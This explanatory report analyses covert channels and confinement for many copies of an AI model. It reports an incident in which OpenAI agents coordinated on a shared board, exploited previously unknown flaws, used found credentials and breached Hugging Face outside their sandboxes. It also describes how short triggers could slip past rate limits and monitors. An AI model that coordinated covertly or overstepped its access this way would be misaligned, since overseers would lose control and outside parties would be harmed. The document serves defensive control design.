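|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of one plan out of eight | 3 | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 26-byte model update | 208 | 3½ minutes | 2 seconds |
| Written finding of 2,000 words | 12,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
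| Five days of messages on the OpenAI agents' board | 101 million | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| Full update of an 8-billion-parameter model | 128 billion | 4,000 years | 41 years |

A limit of 1 bit per second would therefore have made the board useless to the agents without noticeably delaying a trigger. The figure for the board assumes eight bits per character. Even at one bit per character, sending all the messages would have taken about five months, and the agents ran for days.

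The result depends on whether the limit applies to the whole group or to each agent. The board's messages averaged about 0.2 bits per second for each of the 1,200 agents over the five days. Not all agents were active throughout, so the rate for active agents was higher. A limit of 1 bit per second per agent would probably have let most of the messages through, but not the files, which averaged about 3. Gligor notes that the Orange Book doesn't require adding separate channels' rates together, but he recommends doing so when assessing a threat. When a thousand copies can all read what the others write, their combined rate matters much more than the individual rates.

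### Short messages through slow channels

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger, because it describes what a channel can carry over a very long time. They imagined a channel that takes 1 clock tick to send its first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, even though it can send four bits without error in 15 ticks.

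This channel is too slow for almost all joint adaptation, but it can still carry a trigger. If a tick is one second, it can send a 3-bit choice of plan in 7 seconds and a 16-bit message giving a plan and an hour in about 18 hours. A 30-bit message would take 34 years, and the 26-byte update would take longer than the age of the universe.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion" to any capacity limit. The designer specifies how long a message the system may leak, how quickly, and how accurately. For AI copies, the criterion might be that nobody can send all of them three correct bits within an hour. This is much harder to achieve than a limit of 1 bit per second, which allows 3,600 bits in an hour.

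Slowing a channel or making it noisy also hinders honest users. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a shared database in which every user must approve each update, so one user can signal to another by approving or refusing. The system can obscure such signals by making some approvals fail at random. With 15 users and a 10% failure rate, their formulas imply that the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But an honest user then needs nearly five attempts, on average, to complete an update, and two dishonest users could still send three bits in about 20 attempts.

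### Why a small leak can do great harm

Schroeder de Witt goes further and argues that a limit on leaked information may put no limit on harm. His argument concerns senders and receivers that are strategic, meaning that each reasons about what the other will do. Suppose a hospital's computer can leak one bit from each patient's record of a million bits. An ordinary faulty program might leak part of a house number. A strategic program would use the bit to reveal whether the patient has a particular diagnosis, which could cause most of the harm that leaking the whole record would.

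If one fact obviously matters most, the sender and receiver can settle on it without a message, as with a focal point. Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, with shared background serving as a codebook, but says that description leaves out the danger, which is that the agents choose what to preserve according to the harm it can do. He also acknowledges that security researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker, and that game theorists have known since the 1970s that a small signal can select among many joint outcomes. He adds to this work by applying these ideas to confinement, where designers had tended to treat a bound on leakage as if it were a bound on harm.

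He thinks a capacity limit still gives protection if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't have enough in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could send.

The first condition can hold for copies that merely behave alike, such as the thousand that misread the same form, but it did not hold for the agents on OpenAI's board, which constantly reasoned about one another.

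The second condition is unusually hard to meet for copies of one model, since they share their weights and often their instructions. Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that developers could weaken this common background by combining different models, because models from one family agreed more than a mixed group did. Schroeder de Witt cites that study, among others, as evidence that language models coordinate well without messages, but its results were mixed and support that claim less clearly than the citation implies.

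A designer may be able to meet the third condition for joint adaptation but have no realistic way to meet it for triggers. Picking one day of the year on which to act takes about 8.5 bits, while a channel of 1 bit per second carries more than 31 million bits in a year. The designer would have to make the channel almost four million times slower, and copies that communicated so little could hardly collaborate at all. But if the harm requires 100,000 bits of findings within a day, a limit of 1 bit per second already meets the condition.

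Even the third condition may not be strict enough, because a channel with less capacity than a fact's entropy can still carry a rough version of the fact. In Cuff and colleagues' coin-toss example, a tenth of a bit per toss raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 68%. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt says the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is a safer requirement.

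### Where the prepared plan comes from

One bit can select an outcome only if the copies are already able to bring it about. If a thousand copies have no access to a company's bank account, one bit won't let them empty it. The danger therefore depends on what the copies can already do before the signal arrives.

Training can provide much of the information that copies need to coordinate. Every copy of a capable model knows how to delete a file or send an email, so a signal to do so needs no explanation. Copies that start with the same documents might also work out the same plan separately, without sending the 12,000 bits it would take to write one down. But small differences accumulate in a long plan. If a plan involves 20 decisions and each copy makes the usual choice 95% of the time, only about 36% of the copies will arrive at the usual plan. Separate planning should therefore work best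 for short plans, or for actions that succeed even if the copies carry them out in different ways.

Training can't provide facts that arise after it ends, such as a password that someone created last week. The agents at OpenAI soon came up with the idea of a shared board again, even without their old messages, probably in part because of their training. But they had no usable login details for Hugging Face until one agent found some and posted them. If the agents had been unable to post, each would have had to find the details for itself.

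Later copies can also inherit plans from earlier ones through training. Eight plans of 2,000 words each take up only about 12 kilobytes, a tiny part of the training text. If earlier copies write such plans in text that ends up in the training data, every later copy may learn them. A limit on traffic between running copies would not prevent this. OpenAI intends to filter synthetic data (training text that models generate) more strictly for anything that could introduce or reinforce unwanted behaviour. Its report on the incident describes a habit that training strengthened, which is less specific than a plan.

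Shared instructions can also restrain copies. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software from its coding product for customers, instead of the simpler ones it uses for research. The model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task fell by more than 99%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test result may not hold for a thousand copies that can encourage one another. Still, changing the prompt may affect both what copies know about a bit and what they do with it.

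### What each measure stops

The measures available to a developer have very different effects on the two ways of acting together:

| Measure | Effect on synchronized action | Effect on joint adaptation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove storage that several copies can write to and read | Little, if the plan is ready | Removes the common record of findings | Copies repeat one another's work |
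| Erase each copy's memory between runs | Removes plans from earlier runs, but not from training | Findings disappear at the end of a run | Long projects keep starting again |
| Limit the volume of messages | Almost none | Large, if findings are long | Copies can't send full reports |
| Delay messages | None, if the date is already set | Slows every reply | Honest teams wait too |
| Delay actions by random amounts | Prevents exact timing | Small | Slower service |
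| Hide clocks, news and other public cues | Removes those triggers | Small | Copies lack current information |
| Limit the total effect of the group's actions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Blocks some large legitimate actions |

Removing shared storage does the most to hinder joint adaptation, because copies can read a stored finding long after its author has stopped running, and one copy's work can benefit a thousand others. On OpenAI's server, later agents used material that earlier ones had left. Lampson considered storage fairly easy to block once somebody had identified all of it, which he said was the main difficulty.

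The drawbacks of separate storage can be small or large. Gligor explains that dividing a computer's memory into fixed parts may waste whatever the less busy users leave idle, while dividing some other resources has almost no downside. OpenAI's agents needed the server only to install software, so they could presumably have managed with a version they could read but not change. Separation would be harder for copies that write a large program together, because they need to change the same files.

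Erasing memory applies Lampson's rule about remembering nothing between runs. It works only if the copies can't leave notes elsewhere, so a developer would also need to remove shared storage. Erasing memory also can't affect the copies' weights, which are the same at the start of every run.

Delays slow work that takes many rounds more than their effect on the bit rate suggests. The method for finding where two plans differ needs only 800 bits, but it takes about 20 rounds, which is almost three weeks if each round takes a day. The same delay hardly matters to copies that have already agreed to act in March.

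Delaying the actions themselves is more useful against exact synchronization. Suppose the system holds back each copy's action for a random time of up to an hour. Two copies that meant to act at the same moment would then act within one second of each other only about once in 1,800 attempts. This would spoil an act that depends on surprise or on overloading something at a single moment, but it would do little against one that only requires everyone to act on the same day.

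An older technique makes clocks unreliable. Gligor describes "fuzzy time", in which programs see only a randomly distorted clock, and reports that it slowed one system by just 5% to 6%. But an AI copy can often learn the date from an email or a web page, and copies that book flights or follow the news need to know it. The copies could also use any public event they all recognise as a signal, so hiding one event would leave them many others.

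Adding noise to a channel slows triggers and findings by the same factor. Gligor cites an analysis in which extra programs, run only to interfere with a channel, reduced its bandwidth by up to about 75%. At a 75% reduction, a three-second signal would take 12 seconds, and three years of board traffic would take 13. Designers can sometimes avoid most of the slowdown for honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a device called the pump, which stores messages travelling in one direction and sends receipts back at partly random times. The pump makes it hard to send even a short signal quickly through the timing of receipts, and it doesn't slow the system when both sides work at about the same speed.

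### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI's plan after the incident focuses on isolation. The company is restricting outbound connections from its research computers to a short list of approved destinations. Its riskiest tests may have no route to the internet, even through other systems, only a store of saved web pages for tasks that need one. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, such as the server that held the board.

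Isolating the supporting services makes it harder for agents to pool what they find, and closing the routes to the internet limits what they could do to anyone else even if they coordinated. OpenAI also wants separate layers of protection, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole system. This is more realistic than relying on any single barrier, since the agents had found previously unknown flaws.

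The plan includes volumetric detection, which raises an alarm when an unusual amount of data crosses an approved connection. These alarms work better for large transfers than for messages. The board's messages totaled about 12.7 megabytes over five days, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary downloads. The far more numerous file fragments would have been easier to notice, and heavy traffic from agents had already brought down the earlier server.

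OpenAI will also treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason for staff to escalate an alert. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If they can't establish that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. In June, staff had learned about a board but let the test continue.

A response within an hour is fast enough to interrupt joint adaptation. At the early pace of about 400 messages an hour, the July agents would have exchanged some 640,000 bits by then, and their attack on Hugging Face was still more than two days away. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement already knowing what the agents had done. But if copies used a trigger to start a quick action together, they would finish long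 before anyone responded. OpenAI is building a way to stop whole classes of tests at once, which could reduce how long the damage lasts but could only be used after an alarm.

Anthropic's main concern has been theft of model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. Weights are so large that a thief would have to copy them either over a long time or at a suspiciously high speed, and the system can block a transfer when it detects unusual traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed.

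A limit like this can be highly effective against theft without preventing coordination. To make a 16-gigabyte model take 100 days to copy, a company would have to limit outbound traffic to about 15,000 bits per second. By the earlier estimate, all the traffic on the OpenAI agents' board, including the files, averaged roughly 4,100 bits per second, less than a third of that limit. The limit could be looser for larger models. Anthropic's controls also apply to data leaving its systems, whereas most of the board's traffic stayed inside OpenAI's.

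### Which to do first

Schroeder de Witt argues that if designers can't rule out a short hidden signal, they should build systems in which no action the signal could select would cause unacceptable harm. Suppose each of 1,000 copies may spend up to $500 a day without asking anyone. If they all acted on one cue, they could spend $500,000 in a minute. A limit of $20,000 a day for the whole group would prevent this, however the copies had agreed to act. If they normally spend $15,000 a day in total, the limit would seldom interfere with their work.

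He also doubts that better monitoring will restore the protection that capacity limits once gave. He argues that as models improve, overseers mainly get better at watching and narrowing channels, while agents get better at using the remaining capacity. The argument is weaker against overseers who use capable models for other purposes. For example, OpenAI plans to have its own models search continually for flaws in its barriers, which helps limit what agents can reach.

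The best reason to start with shared stores is that a list of possible outcomes can go out of date as copies pool their discoveries. The OpenAI agents began in isolated sandboxes, from which they should not have been able to harm Hugging Face. They reached it by finding flaws and combining what different agents had discovered. An 8 July assessment of what the copies could do would have been wrong by 11 July. Limits on outcomes are therefore more dependable when the copies can't pool discoveries that extend their reach.

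Which limit to set first should depend on what the copies can already do. A company whose copies can move money or delete customers' data should first limit the combined effect of those actions, because the copies may need only a trigger to do serious harm. In a research sandbox where copies start with almost no outside access, developers should first close unapproved shared stores, because the copies would probably have to learn a lot before they could do serious harm. Developers can set either kind of limit without knowing which covert channels exist.

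Both priorities make work harder for teams that are supposed to collaborate. OpenAI, which gives its models an official collaboration tool, says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Moskowitz and Kang warn designers against building a "secure brick", a system so well protected that it does nothing useful. A company could keep the official tool, record everything that passes through it, and remove other places where copies can leave notes. Honest copies could still send whole reports, and staff could at least read what went through the tool.

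A narrower tool would be enough for some work. In Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, a short structured exchange worked much better than a long free discussion. Copies dividing up 1,024 known bugs need 10 bits to claim one, so a form with a single numbered field would be enough. Like Lampson's bill, the form restricts what each message can carry. It would not help a copy that found an unlisted bug, and copies could still use the 10 bits to pick one of eight prepared plans.
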